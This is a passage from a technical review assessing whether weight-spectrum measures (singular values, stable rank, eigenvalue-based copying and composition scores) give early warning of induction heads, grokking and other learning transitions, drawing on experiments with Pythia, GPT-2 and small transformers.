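The lead can be longer if one part of the mechanism is useful by itself, because the network may build that part long before the others. But finding such a part is weaker evidence that the rest will follow, as Howe's false alarms from previous-token heads showed.

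### Gradual and abrupt transitions

Scientists who study climate and ecosystems look for another kind of warning, called critical slowing down. A climate or ecosystem is like a ball that gets small random pushes at the bottom of a valley. The shallower the valley, the more slowly the ball returns after each push and the further it wanders.

In the simplest mathematical version, the ball rolls back towards the bottom of the valley at a speed equal to k times its distance from the bottom, where k measures the valley's steepness. The recovery time is proportional to 1/k, and the variance of the ball's position under steady random pushes is too. If the valley flattens until k falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery takes ten times as long and the variance is ten times as large. An observer can measure both changes while the ball is still in the valley.

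These changes come before a gradual transition, in which the valley flattens and its lowest point then shifts smoothly to a new place. An abrupt jump between two stable states may come without warning. If a ridge separates two valleys, a chance push can carry the ball over it before the first valley has flattened at all. Some abrupt jumps do come with a warning, because the first valley flattens and disappears before the ball leaves. The suddenness of a jump therefore doesn't show whether it could have been predicted.

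Applying this to training has several problems. The theory describes a system that has settled near a resting point, while the weights in training keep moving downhill. The random pushes also change in size for reasons unrelated to a new mechanism. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it later, and a higher learning rate makes the weights fluctuate more even if the valley has the same shape. Flat directions are also common. Xu cites earlier measurements of the loss that found a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones.

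In the two-part example, the behaviour rises fairly suddenly but without critical slowing down. At the start, a and b are close to a point that they move away from rather than return to, so there is no recovery to slow down. Together they grow by about 0.1% per step until the behaviour is well under way, and this growth is the only advance sign.

Checkpoints are also often too far apart to measure how quickly the weights recover from a disturbance. Suppose recovery normally takes 50 steps, and this rises to 500 as a transition approaches. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so even with the slower recovery, the correlation between fluctuations at neighbouring checkpoints would be only 0.14. An increase in the size of the fluctuations could still be measured in principle, but that takes many checkpoints, and ordinary learning moves the weights in the meantime.

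The BBP transition is separate from all of this, although physicists would call both phase transitions. It is the point at which a growing pattern becomes visible in the spectrum. The pattern may grow smoothly past this threshold without changing the network's behaviour, and behaviour may also change while every pattern involved is still inside the bulk.

### Trained weights are not random noise

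The basic threshold calculation assumes that the pattern is unrelated to the noise and that the rest of the matrix is random. Neither assumption is true of a trained network. Information passes through the random starting weights on its way to each layer, so the patterns that training adds depend on those weights.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon extended the theory to allow for this dependence in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026). They defined the "BBP time" as the first moment in training when a singular value leaves the bulk. Their predictions matched the largest singular values in small networks with three hidden layers. They also trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The bulk stayed in place while a few singular values left it, and this happened in much the same way in networks 256 and 2,048 units wide.

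This helps anyone who wants to set an alarm on a small model and use it on a larger one, but the benefit depends on how the network and its learning rate are scaled. In the paper's linear networks, the BBP time was similar across widths under one scaling rule, called μP, but varied strongly with width under another.

In GPT-style language models, however, and in classifiers trained on ImageNet, an image collection with many more classes, training reshaped the whole bulk of singular values instead of pushing a few out of it. Lauditi and colleagues connect this to the large number of outputs, and they reproduced the effect in a simple linear network with many outputs. A language model has an output for every possible next token, often tens of thousands. The theory therefore works worst for the models that the proposal is mainly about, and a monitor that only counts outliers would miss much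 of what training does to them.

Outliers can also appear without any learned pattern. In the earlier random matrix, each row has a length of about 1. Tripling every entry in one row makes its length about 3, and the matrix must then have a singular value at least that large. This is well beyond the edge at 2, even though every entry is still random. Uneven noise like this could arise if some weights receive larger updates than others.

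Xu measured how uneven the noise is in update windows, but not in weight matrices. If the noise were equally strong in every weight, the standard deviation of the eigenvalues it produced in a window would be about 0.1% of their average. It was between 26% and 50% in GPT-2, and 69% in one window of the story model. Xu puts this spread at 229 to 576 times the random-matrix prediction and attributes the excess to the optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

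These figures assume that the smaller eigenvalues are noise, a view Xu dropped in the follow-up. The follow-up puts the BBP threshold for the story model at about 1.3 and the smallest singular value at 12 or more. Across both models, the singular values are roughly 9 to 300 times the threshold.

This comparison does not establish that the noise is negligible, because the threshold applies to a pattern's strength before noise is added, while the singular values in the window include the noise. In Xu's own noise model, where p is the number of weights and ν is the size of the noise in each, a window of ten updates has a threshold of ν(9p)^(1/4), and pure noise gives singular values of about ν√p. With 160 million weights, pure noise would therefore give singular values about 65 times the threshold, well within the range Xu observed.

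The wide spread of the eigenvalues is better evidence that the updates are not uniform noise. But it doesn't show whether a new mechanism is forming, because the eigenvalues would also spread out if the noise were stronger in some weights or the learning rate changed during the window. A developer would therefore do better to set an alarm threshold from the ordinary variation in earlier, comparable training runs than from the random-matrix formula.

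## Can the weights reveal an induction head as it forms?

Induction heads are a good first test for a weight alarm, because researchers know what these heads compute and roughly when they form. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers, many of them throughout training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this period, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

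Switching off the induction heads in small finished models without MLPs removed almost all of this advantage. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows only that the finished model depends on the heads, not that their formation produced the ability. To test whether it did, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which makes induction much easier to learn. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models gained it earlier.

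### What the weights must contain

In the sequence "A B C A B ?", where each letter is a token, a model with an induction head predicts C. It does this in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back from each position and copies the token it finds there. The vector at C now also contains the information that B came before.
2. At the second B, the induction head forms a query for B. The query matches the key at C, because that key comes from the copied information, so the head attends to C.
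3. The induction head's output-value matrix turns what it finds at C into a higher score for C as the next token.

Each of the two heads therefore needs a particular pattern in both of its combined matrices.

| Head | Query-key matrix | Output-value matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Matches each position with the one before it | Copies the token into directions that a later head can read |
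| Induction head | Matches the current token with the copied token | Raises the score of the token it attends to |

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found these patterns in a small trained model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. The model had to give the label that had followed an item earlier in the sequence. When they rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions, each step appeared as a line of large entries along or next to the diagonal of a table whose other entries were mostly small.

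Because of this diagonal shape, an alarm designed for a single dominant direction could miss the formation of an induction head altogether. A matrix with the same number along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere treats every token alike, so all its singular values are equal. If a pattern like this grows in a head that works in 64 dimensions, up to 64 singular values rise together, and the stable rank moves towards 64 instead of 1. Each of those directions also has to leave the noise bulk separately.

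### Testing for copying and composition

Singular values also can't show whether a head copies a token or suppresses it, but eigenvalues can, because they preserve sign. The three examples below are output-value tables for a vocabulary of two tokens. Each row shows how attending to one token changes the scores of both.

| Rows of the table | Effect | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
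| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Each token raises its own score | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | Each token lowers its own score | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Each token raises the other's score | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A simple copying score divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1, −1 and 0 for the three tables, and about 0 for a random matrix. For a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but a program can compute the eigenvalues from a 64-by-64 matrix, as it can the singular values.

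The copying score isn't a perfect test of copying. A table with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, which give it a perfect score even though the first token's effect on itself is negative. A bigger problem is that many heads copy without being induction heads. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, even though one-layer models can't form induction heads. So a rise in copying scores doesn't by itself show that an induction head has formed.

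The more distinctive evidence is the connection between the two heads. If W_OV is the output-value matrix of the earlier head and W_QK the query-key matrix of the later one, their composition score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's keys ignore, and higher if the directions match. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the main links ran from one previous-token head in the first layer to several heads in the second, which were the induction heads. After a software bug came to light, a corrected calculation found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

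The score is fairly small even for a perfect link. With vectors of 768 entries, as in GPT-2, two unrelated random matrices score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Two 64-dimensional heads that match perfectly, with equal strength in every direction, score 1/√64, or 0.125. A partly formed link scores somewhere in between.

A further test combines the two ideas by following a token through the previous-token head and into the induction head's query-key matrix, then checking whether the eigenvalues of the result are positive. If they are, the head attends to places where the previous token matches the current one. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had almost entirely positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. Researchers can compute this signature of a known mechanism without running the model.

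However, the researchers tried this weight-based test on fully formed heads in a tiny model. Olsson and colleagues abandoned such tests in their larger models because MLPs make the analysis much more complicated, and they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with model size. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 70,656 pairs of heads in different layers. With that many pairs, even a low rate of chance matches would produce many false alarms.

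The signature also depends on the architecture. In the models whose heads could mix each token's key with the previous token's, a single layer is enough for induction. The composition score would not detect induction heads in that layer, because they don't need a previous-token head.

### Reading what a head does from its parameters

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extended weight-based tests to much larger models. Its method, MAPS, builds the same kind of output-value table for the model's whole vocabulary. To find heads that map countries to capitals, for example, it takes pairs such as France and Paris and counts how often the capital is among the highest entries in the country's row (the top ten in most of the models). A head qualifies if this holds for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold Elhelo and Geva chose partly by comparison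 with random heads.

They applied MAPS to 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters, and checked the results by running the models. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the MAPS score correlated with what heads actually promoted at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. For copying, the correlation was 0.76 when a head attended only to the token in question and 0.73 in ordinary use.

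They also switched off the heads that MAPS picked out. In Pythia-12B, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on that task from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Removing the copying heads cut copying accuracy from 100% to 68%, the smallest relative drop among the relations they reported. Either MAPS missed some copying heads, or the model can copy in other ways.

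MAPS can also describe heads without a list of relations. It picks the tokens that a head's output-value matrix amplifies most, and a language model then looks for a pattern in what the head promotes for them. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. In a comparison with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed.

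MAPS is data-free in the strict sense, and it is good evidence that finished weights contain readable information about what heads do. However, it uses only the output-value matrix, so it can detect the copying half of an induction head but not the matching half. It also misses features that depend on position, so it can't detect previous-token heads, the part that Howe found forms first. Early checkpoints would be even harder to read, because the table depends on token vectors that start out random.

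Looking only at the query-key side has the opposite weakness. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for training examples that promote induction heads, and the search worked less well when it scored heads only on where they attend. A weight-based alarm for induction heads would need to check both halves of the head and its link to an earlier head.

### How the parts come together

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how induction heads form in a two-layer model without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images with arbitrary labels, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes. For a while the model guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then the loss fell suddenly, induction heads appeared, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

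To find the cause of the drop, Singh and colleagues repeated the training while holding selected activations at chosen values throughout. This let them separate three parts of the circuit, each of which develops smoothly. The interaction between the parts may make the drop look sudden. Earlier research had concentrated on how the head finds the right token and had often assumed that copying it was easy. Singh and colleagues found that copying is a separate part whose progress also affects when the drop happens.

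An early warning needs smooth growth behind a sudden change in behaviour, as in the example of two parts whose strengths multiply. But Singh and colleagues worked with activations, so their results don't show whether each part would stand out from the noise in the weights.

They also found a lot of redundancy among the eight heads in the second layer, all of which showed some induction behaviour. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together did about as well. Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed into them, with no one-to-one pairing. With 24 possible links instead of one, each pair's composition score could stay modest even when the whole circuit works well.

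Muşat and colleagues instead simplified the problem until they could solve it. They proved that training changes the weights of their simplified transformer in only 19 independent ways, whatever the model's size. With vectors of length 100, for instance, 19 numbers describe the state of 280,000 weights. Only three of the 19 grew large, one for each step of the induction circuit. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner. They also proved that under this restriction, the three always emerge in the same order.

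A monitor for this model would need to track only three numbers. But the proof assumes that every weight starts at exactly zero, that each training step uses the entire data distribution, and that the data have no preferred direction. The simplified model also has no separate query, key and value matrices. A language model starts from random weights and learns many other things in the same matrices, so nobody knows in advance which three combinations of weights to track.

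### Query-key spectra across Pythia's checkpoints

The most extensive weight-only study of heads during pretraining is *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, a 2026 blog post still marked as a work in progress. It tracks the query-key matrices of all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B across about 154 checkpoints.

In the four heads the post examines most closely, one singular value became dominant almost immediately. The spectrum then flattened, and later narrowed again by different amounts in different heads. Stable rank fell sharply early in training in all 16 first-layer heads. In most of them, it reached its lowest point before step 20,000 and then slowly rose. Most heads in the model followed the same general pattern, but some stayed near their starting stable rank for a long time and then changed quickly.

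These curves show that heads go through distinct changes at different times, and that a monitor could detect these changes without running the model, but they don't establish that any of them is an induction head forming. Stable rank falls in most heads, so a fall can't single out the few that perform induction. The post also has no random baseline for the spectra yet. It sorts the heads' histories into two broad types but leaves open whether those types match what the heads do.

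An obvious next step would be to measure the same heads' induction behaviour at the same checkpoints and compare it with the curves. The post's spectra would still cover only half of each head, because they leave out the output-value matrices.

### Tracking heads by their outputs

Two papers by Xu connect a spectral signal to induction heads, but the signal comes from activations, not weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) runs each checkpoint on 2,000 sequences in which a random pair of tokens A B appears, followed by filler and then A again. Xu collects one head's outputs at the final A into a matrix and computes how many directions those outputs use. The value is near 1 for a head that always attends to the same place and higher for a head whose output depends on the content of the sequence.

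This still requires data, and the test sequences assume that someone is already looking for induction. The signal may also give no advance warning. In a model with 51 million parameters that learned to recall a code word, the value for four heads rose from about 2 to more than 20, mostly between steps 400 and 800, and accuracy rose from 5% to at least 50% over the same steps. The signal did identify heads that mattered, since removing those four later cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others in the same layer had no effect. Runs with other random seeds used different heads.

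*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a longer lead in models with about a billion active parameters. In the table below, selectivity is how strongly Pythia-1B's main induction head attends to the correct token, compared with uniform attention. Xu counts a head as an induction head once its selectivity reaches 50.

| Step | Tokens | Directions in the head's output | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
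| 64 | 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion tokens. But the main analysis has no measurements between steps 512 and 3,000. In a separate check at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, at least one head already had a selectivity of 125. If it was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold. The signal also halved between steps 256 and 512, so someone monitoring the training run might well have dismissed the first rise as a fluctuation.

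### Attention sinks

The same rise in a head's output directions also occurs in heads unrelated to induction. Many heads become attention sinks, putting much of their attention on the first token of the text regardless of its content. By the end of training, 58% of the heads in Pythia-1B and 81% of those in OLMo-1B, another open model, met Xu's criterion for a sink. In the sink heads that Xu plotted, the spectral signal rose two to four checkpoints before the head became a sink, compared with one or two for induction heads.

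The heads with the strongest signal are therefore often not induction heads. In the billion-parameter models, sink heads and some general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above induction heads. The sink heads did so because their signal stayed high for longer. Xu separates the types by measuring where each head attends, which again requires running the model.

Sinks could also trigger an alarm at the wrong time. OLMo-1B had its first group of three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but its share of sink heads jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. A monitor that responded to large changes across many heads would be more likely to detect the sinks than the induction heads.

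Xu also made a small comparison of weights and induction across 640 heads in three models. Xu computed the stable rank of each head's output matrix, its largest singular value and a count of its active directions. None of these had a correlation with induction selectivity above 0.29 in absolute value. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether ordinary weight spectra can identify induction heads, and the result is negative. It doesn't rule out the copying and composition tests, which use eigenvalues and links between heads instead of the singular values of one matrix.

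Even a reliable signature would need careful interpretation later in training, because the heads that perform induction change. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that passed Xu's test either when it was first passed or at the end of training passed it at both points. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, one head's selectivity fell from 156 to 1. It had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which is also part of the induction process, and removing it still reduced accuracy. The heads that lost selectivity in Pythia-1B became sinks instead, and removing them had no effect. So when one head loses its induction signature, that is not evidence that the model has lost the ability.

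### The checkpoints available and the date to beat

Public checkpoints are too far apart to show how early a weight signal appears. Pythia's models process 2,097,152 tokens per step, according to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced them, so the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to steps 1,192 to 2,384. The only checkpoint saved in that range is step 2,000. In Pythia-1B, the first strong induction heads probably formed earlier, between steps 512 and 1,000, where no checkpoints were saved.

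Training a new model solves this problem at small scale. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained its own version of the 14-million-parameter Pythia and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, which puts 12 checkpoints between steps 1,192 and 2,384. The study tracked induction heads as they formed by running the model, but checkpoints this close together would also work for testing weight signals.

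Such a test would need to do better than a forecast that requires no checkpoints. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per step) and context lengths (the number of tokens per sequence). From 35 models they derived an equation for the step U at which induction heads form:

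U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, C is the context length and T is a constant. The number of parameters made no significant difference. When the batch size doubles, induction heads form in 23% fewer steps, but the model will have seen 55% more tokens by then. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed formation points was 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

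Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The paper gives T as 750,000, which puts formation at about step 511, or 1.1 billion tokens. But it also gives T as e^13.26, which is about 574,000 and puts formation at step 391, or 0.8 billion tokens. Both estimates are well before the range Olsson and colleagues reported for their own models. They are closer to Xu's measurements of Pythia-1B, where the main head's selectivity was 3.9 at step 512 but at least one head had reached 125 by step 1,000.

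The equation is less precise for a single run than its correlation of 0.98 suggests. If formation points typically differ from the average by a factor of four, the typical error is still about 30%, so a weight signal has some room to improve on the predicted date. It could also show which heads are involved, which the equation can't.

The equation also assumes that the heads will form. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 16 tokens, it predicts that they will form at about step 37,000 or 48,000, depending on the value of T. When Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with those settings for a billion tokens, or about 3.9 million steps, no induction heads formed, so a useful weight alarm would have given no warning during that run.

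## How much warning have weight spectra given in experiments?

The easiest place to look for a warning is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often quite suddenly, begins to answer new examples correctly. A standard task is modular addition, such as adding two numbers below 97 and giving the remainder after division by 97. The network trains on about a third of the possible pairs, and researchers test it on the rest. Training accuracy gives no warning of the later improvement on new pairs, because it is already near 100%. Researchers also have only one new ability to look for, and they can easily tell when it appears.

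### Effective rank on modular addition

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers on this task, and 29 of them grokked. All 29 had memorised their training pairs by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In every network, the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the MLP fell sharply around the time the network reached 95%. The fall was steepest about 900 steps after that point, whether the network grokked early or late. Effective rank is therefore a good marker of grokking, but a warning based on the steepest fall would usually come too late.

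The fall began on average about 1,900 steps before the 95% mark, but test accuracy already averaged 34% by then, compared with about 1% for guessing. In 28 of the 29 networks, accuracy had passed 10% typically 1,750 steps before the fall began, so ordinary testing would have revealed the change first. Mehendale and Chopra also found the start of the fall by working back from its steepest point, which a monitor can't do during training.

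A monitor would also have to ignore an even earlier fall in effective rank. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their size. This alone reduced effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. Effective rank then fell by a further 60% in networks that grokked, and by 15% to 23% in seven that only memorised. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay than the rest, which may explain part of the difference.

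In a simpler network, an MLP with one hidden layer, effective rank gave no warning of grokking. It rose slightly while test accuracy climbed, and in all 45 runs across three tasks it started to fall only after grokking. On modular addition, the delay averaged 6,400 steps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss (the loss on examples held out of training) dropped at the same time as low rank began, so low rank gave no warning there either.

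Low rank doesn't seem to be a necessary step towards grokking either. When Mehendale and Chopra limited the transformer's matrix to 32 directions from the start, grokking began on average at step 14,350, compared with 14,100 for similar networks without the limit. Tighter limits made grokking less reliable.

They also tested a signal that relies on knowing the finished mechanism. Networks that grok modular addition represent numbers as waves, so their weights become periodic. A score for this periodicity, computed from the weights alone, rose before the onset in nearly every transformer that grokked. But it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked, and in five MLPs trained on random labels, where there was no rule to learn. Howe's previous-token heads caused the same kind of false alarm.

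### Attention matrices on two other tasks

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looked for grokking signals in two other tasks. In the Dyck task, a network reads a string of brackets and keeps track of how many are open. In SCAN, the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu analysed the attention weights of three runs on each task.

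In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu had seen the largest singular value separate from the second before the network generalised. On the new tasks, the gap between them was still small when the network generalised, and it kept growing for thousands of steps afterwards.

Another measure, the query-key commutator ‖W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q‖, did better. It measures how far the query and key matrices are from commuting, which means giving the same result when multiplied in either order. It started high and fell during training, with a temporary peak or stall on the way down.

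| Task | Step of the commutator peak in the three runs | Step at which the three runs first reached 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 600, 600, 600 | 600, 1,000, 1,400 |
| SCAN | 1,500, 1,500, 1,500 | 2,500, 3,000, 4,000 |

Xu counts this as six successes out of six, because the peak never came after generalisation. In one run, though, the two came at the same step, so there was no warning. More importantly, the peak came at the same time in every run of a task, so it did not indicate which run would generalise first, and a fixed step number for each task would have been equally informative. The checkpoints were 200 to 500 steps apart, which may have hidden small differences in timing.

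The commutator is also an odd thing to monitor, because it can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Attention depends on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which stays the same if you apply the same rotation to the outputs of both matrices. For example, if W_Q has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the commutator is zero. Rotating both outputs by a quarter turn raises it to 1.4 without changing how the head attends.

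Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, none of which generalised. But the controls had no weight decay, while the runs that grokked had a lot of it, and weight decay alone changes these measures. For example, halving both matrices cuts the commutator to a quarter. The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect little more than weight decay. A better control would be a network with the same weight decay that memorises its data and never generalises.

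The lead also depends on when the network is judged to have learned the ability. Xu measured the share of the weights' movement since the start of training that lay along a single direction. In one Dyck run, this share peaked at step 600 and then declined. Xu calls this a lead of 2,300 steps because the network did not hold 98% accuracy for three tests in a row until step 2,900. But the same run first reached 95% at step 600, so there was no lead by the standard in the table. On SCAN, the share was still rising when the network generalised, so it gave no warning by any standard.

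Xu also tried update windows of three to five differences between checkpoints. In all six runs, the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values shrank before generalisation, by a factor of between 4.5 and 50. But the gap depends on the square of the updates' size, so it would shrink 49-fold if every update became seven times smaller without changing direction. Xu measured the shrinkage from the earlier peak to the step of generalisation, so these figures don't show when an alarm would have sounded. The ratio between neighbouring singular values, which doesn't depend on overall size, did not spike dramatically.

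Xu's main warning signal rose earlier than any of these, but computing it requires data because it compares training steps on different batches.

### Weight norm and correlation traps

An even simpler data-free signal is the overall size of the weights, or weight norm. For a single matrix, this is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) used the weight norm as a baseline for a different measure, which needs held-out data. The baseline raised an alarm when the norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm was too late, by an average of 450 steps.

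On a harder task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, the same alarm went off 12,600 steps before the network generalised at step 20,200. This is by far the longest lead for a data-free signal in these experiments, but it comes from a single run, with no comparison run that failed to generalise. The alarm may have detected only that weight decay was shrinking the weights, which can happen whether or not a network is about to learn anything.

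Correlation traps are singular values that still lie far outside the noise bulk after a weight matrix's entries are shuffled to destroy any learned arrangement. They are a sign of overfitting rather than of a new ability. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. It grokked, but much later its test accuracy collapsed. Neither of the two layers they examined had any traps before grokking or at peak accuracy. By the end, the first layer had an average of 7.5 and the second had one. The traps multiplied as accuracy fell, so they are better evidence of overfitting in progress than of overfitting to come. With weight decay, there were fewer traps and accuracy fell less. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026),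 Prakash and Martin add that some traps are harmless. Finding traps requires only the weights, but they identify the harmless ones by running the model on random inputs.

### Update windows in language models

Language models don't usually have one sudden transition that dominates training, so Xu's experiments with update windows compare the singular values with validation loss instead. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter story model for 10,000 steps with each of four random seeds, using windows of ten differences.

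In every seed, the ratio of the second singular value to the third rose from about 1.2 to a peak of between 1.6 and 1.9 while the model made most of its progress. It stayed high from about step 5,000 to step 7,000, then fell below 1.2 at around step 7,500, give or take 300 steps. Validation loss levelled off at about the same time or up to 200 steps later. Checkpoints were 200 steps apart, so the fall came at most one checkpoint before the loss levelled off.

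During the final phase, the ratio and the loss had an average correlation of 0.94 under one definition of the phase's boundaries and 0.64 under another. Correlations like these are common when two quantities both decline over a short stretch. Over whole runs, after Xu subtracted the slow trends, the strongest correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 depending on the seed. A simpler measure, the length of the average update, did better in two of the four seeds.

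A falling loss also came with a rising ratio early in training but a falling ratio later, so someone watching the ratio would need to know the phase of training to interpret it.

Xu's second model was GPT-2. For both models, Xu shifted the ratio and loss curves against each other to find where they matched best. The table shows whether the ratio led or lagged the loss, with the size of the correlation in brackets.

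| Differences in the window | Steps covered | Story model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 200 steps behind (0.74) | 200 steps behind (0.87) |
| 15 | 3,000 | 400 steps behind (0.09) | not reported |
| 20 | 4,000 | 200 steps ahead (0.55) | level (0.80) |
| 25 | 5,000 | 800 steps ahead (0.15) | not reported |
| 30 | 6,000 | not reported | 400 steps ahead (0.88) |

The ratio gives advance warning only with longer windows, and its longest lead in the story model has a correlation of only 0.15. The story model's figures also seem to describe only its best seed, since the correlation for a window of ten is the same as that seed's.

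It is unclear whether anyone could use these leads during training. Xu's definition labels each window by its first update. If the lags use the same labels, a window of 20 updates labelled step 5,000 includes training up to step 9,000, so nobody could compute it before then. A lead of 200 steps would therefore give no usable warning. This labelling would also explain why longer windows appear to be further ahead, even though averaging over a longer period normally delays a signal.

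Xu also tested whether adding past values of the ratio improves a prediction of the loss based on its own past values. In GPT-2 with a window of 20 updates, it did, and the loss did not significantly help to predict the ratio. With a window of 10, the loss was by far the better predictor, and with a window of 30, each helped to predict the other. Xu advises caution because there were only about 50 checkpoints. The overlap between windows is another reason for caution, since neighbouring windows of 20 share 19 updates.

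Choosing the right ratio is also difficult. For GPT-2 with a window of ten, Xu compared all the ratios and picked the one between the third and fourth singular values because it followed validation loss most closely. The ratio that had worked for the story model had the weakest reported correlation, 0.21. With longer windows, the ratio between the first and second values was best. A developer who needs validation loss to choose the signal loses much of the advantage of a signal that requires no data, and still would not know which ratio to watch in the next model.

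### A change of data, or of learning rate?

One result from the GPT-2 run looks like a clear success. At step 17,800, Xu switched the training text from FineWeb to OpenWebText, both collections of web pages. The ratio changed sharply, and three statistical methods placed the change within 200 to 400 steps of the switch.

However, the learning-rate schedule switched from a cosine curve to a constant rate at the same point. The learning rate affects the size of every update, so a window that spans the switch could look unusual even if the text had stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, Xu would need one run that changes only the data and another that changes only the schedule. The change was also visible in the validation loss, which fell from 3.29 to 3.16 between the checkpoints on either side of the switch, a bigger drop than in the previous 3,800 steps.

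Xu accepts that at this scale the method has no practical advantage over measuring validation loss. This limitation is more serious for detecting new capabilities, because overall loss barely changes when they appear. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. Average loss then falls by 0.005 nats, which is about how much GPT-2's loss fell in 450 steps of ordinary training before the switch. A change this small could easily go unnoticed in a signal that follows overall loss.

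The experiments didn't test for any specific skill, so they can't show whether the ratio would have changed when one appeared. They suggest that such a change would be hard to trace to a particular group of weights. When Xu computed the ratio separately for eight groups of weights in GPT-2, each group's ratio had a correlation above 0.82 with validation loss.

### Deciding when to stop

He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, used a weight spectrum to decide when to stop training. They trained three models with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters for 205 epochs (passes through the data) to translate English into Chinese. They compared the attention matrices and chose to watch the first layer's value matrix because its large singular values followed a power law most consistently.

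In the largest model, the heavy-tail exponent of this matrix fell from 9.9 after the first epoch to 2.4 after 50, then rose to 3.1 after 200, which means the tail became much heavier and then slightly lighter. The rule from He and colleagues is to stop training when the tail best fits a power law, after allowing for the number of values in the tail. This rule gave epoch 100 for the two smaller models and epoch 50 for the largest.

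The rule saved at least half of the training, with a modest increase in validation loss. Loss at the stopping point was 1.5%, 1.4% and 3.9% higher than at the end, with the largest gap in the largest model. All three models went on to do better after the stopping point, although He and colleagues describe it as the point where the model generalises best. If the aim is a reasonable compromise, a fixed limit of 100 epochs might also have worked, but they did not make that comparison.

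The rule would also be harder to apply during a run, because it depends on finding the highest point on a curve, and nobody can be sure that a curve has peaked until it has been falling for a while. He and colleagues analyzed the spectrum at epochs 1 to 55 and then in short blocks starting at epochs 100, 150 and 200. If they applied the stopping rule to the same epochs, the peak at epoch 100 in two of the models might really have come earlier, between epochs 55 and 100. They also set the start of the tail at a value taken from the same three models, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

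### Spectra that settle early

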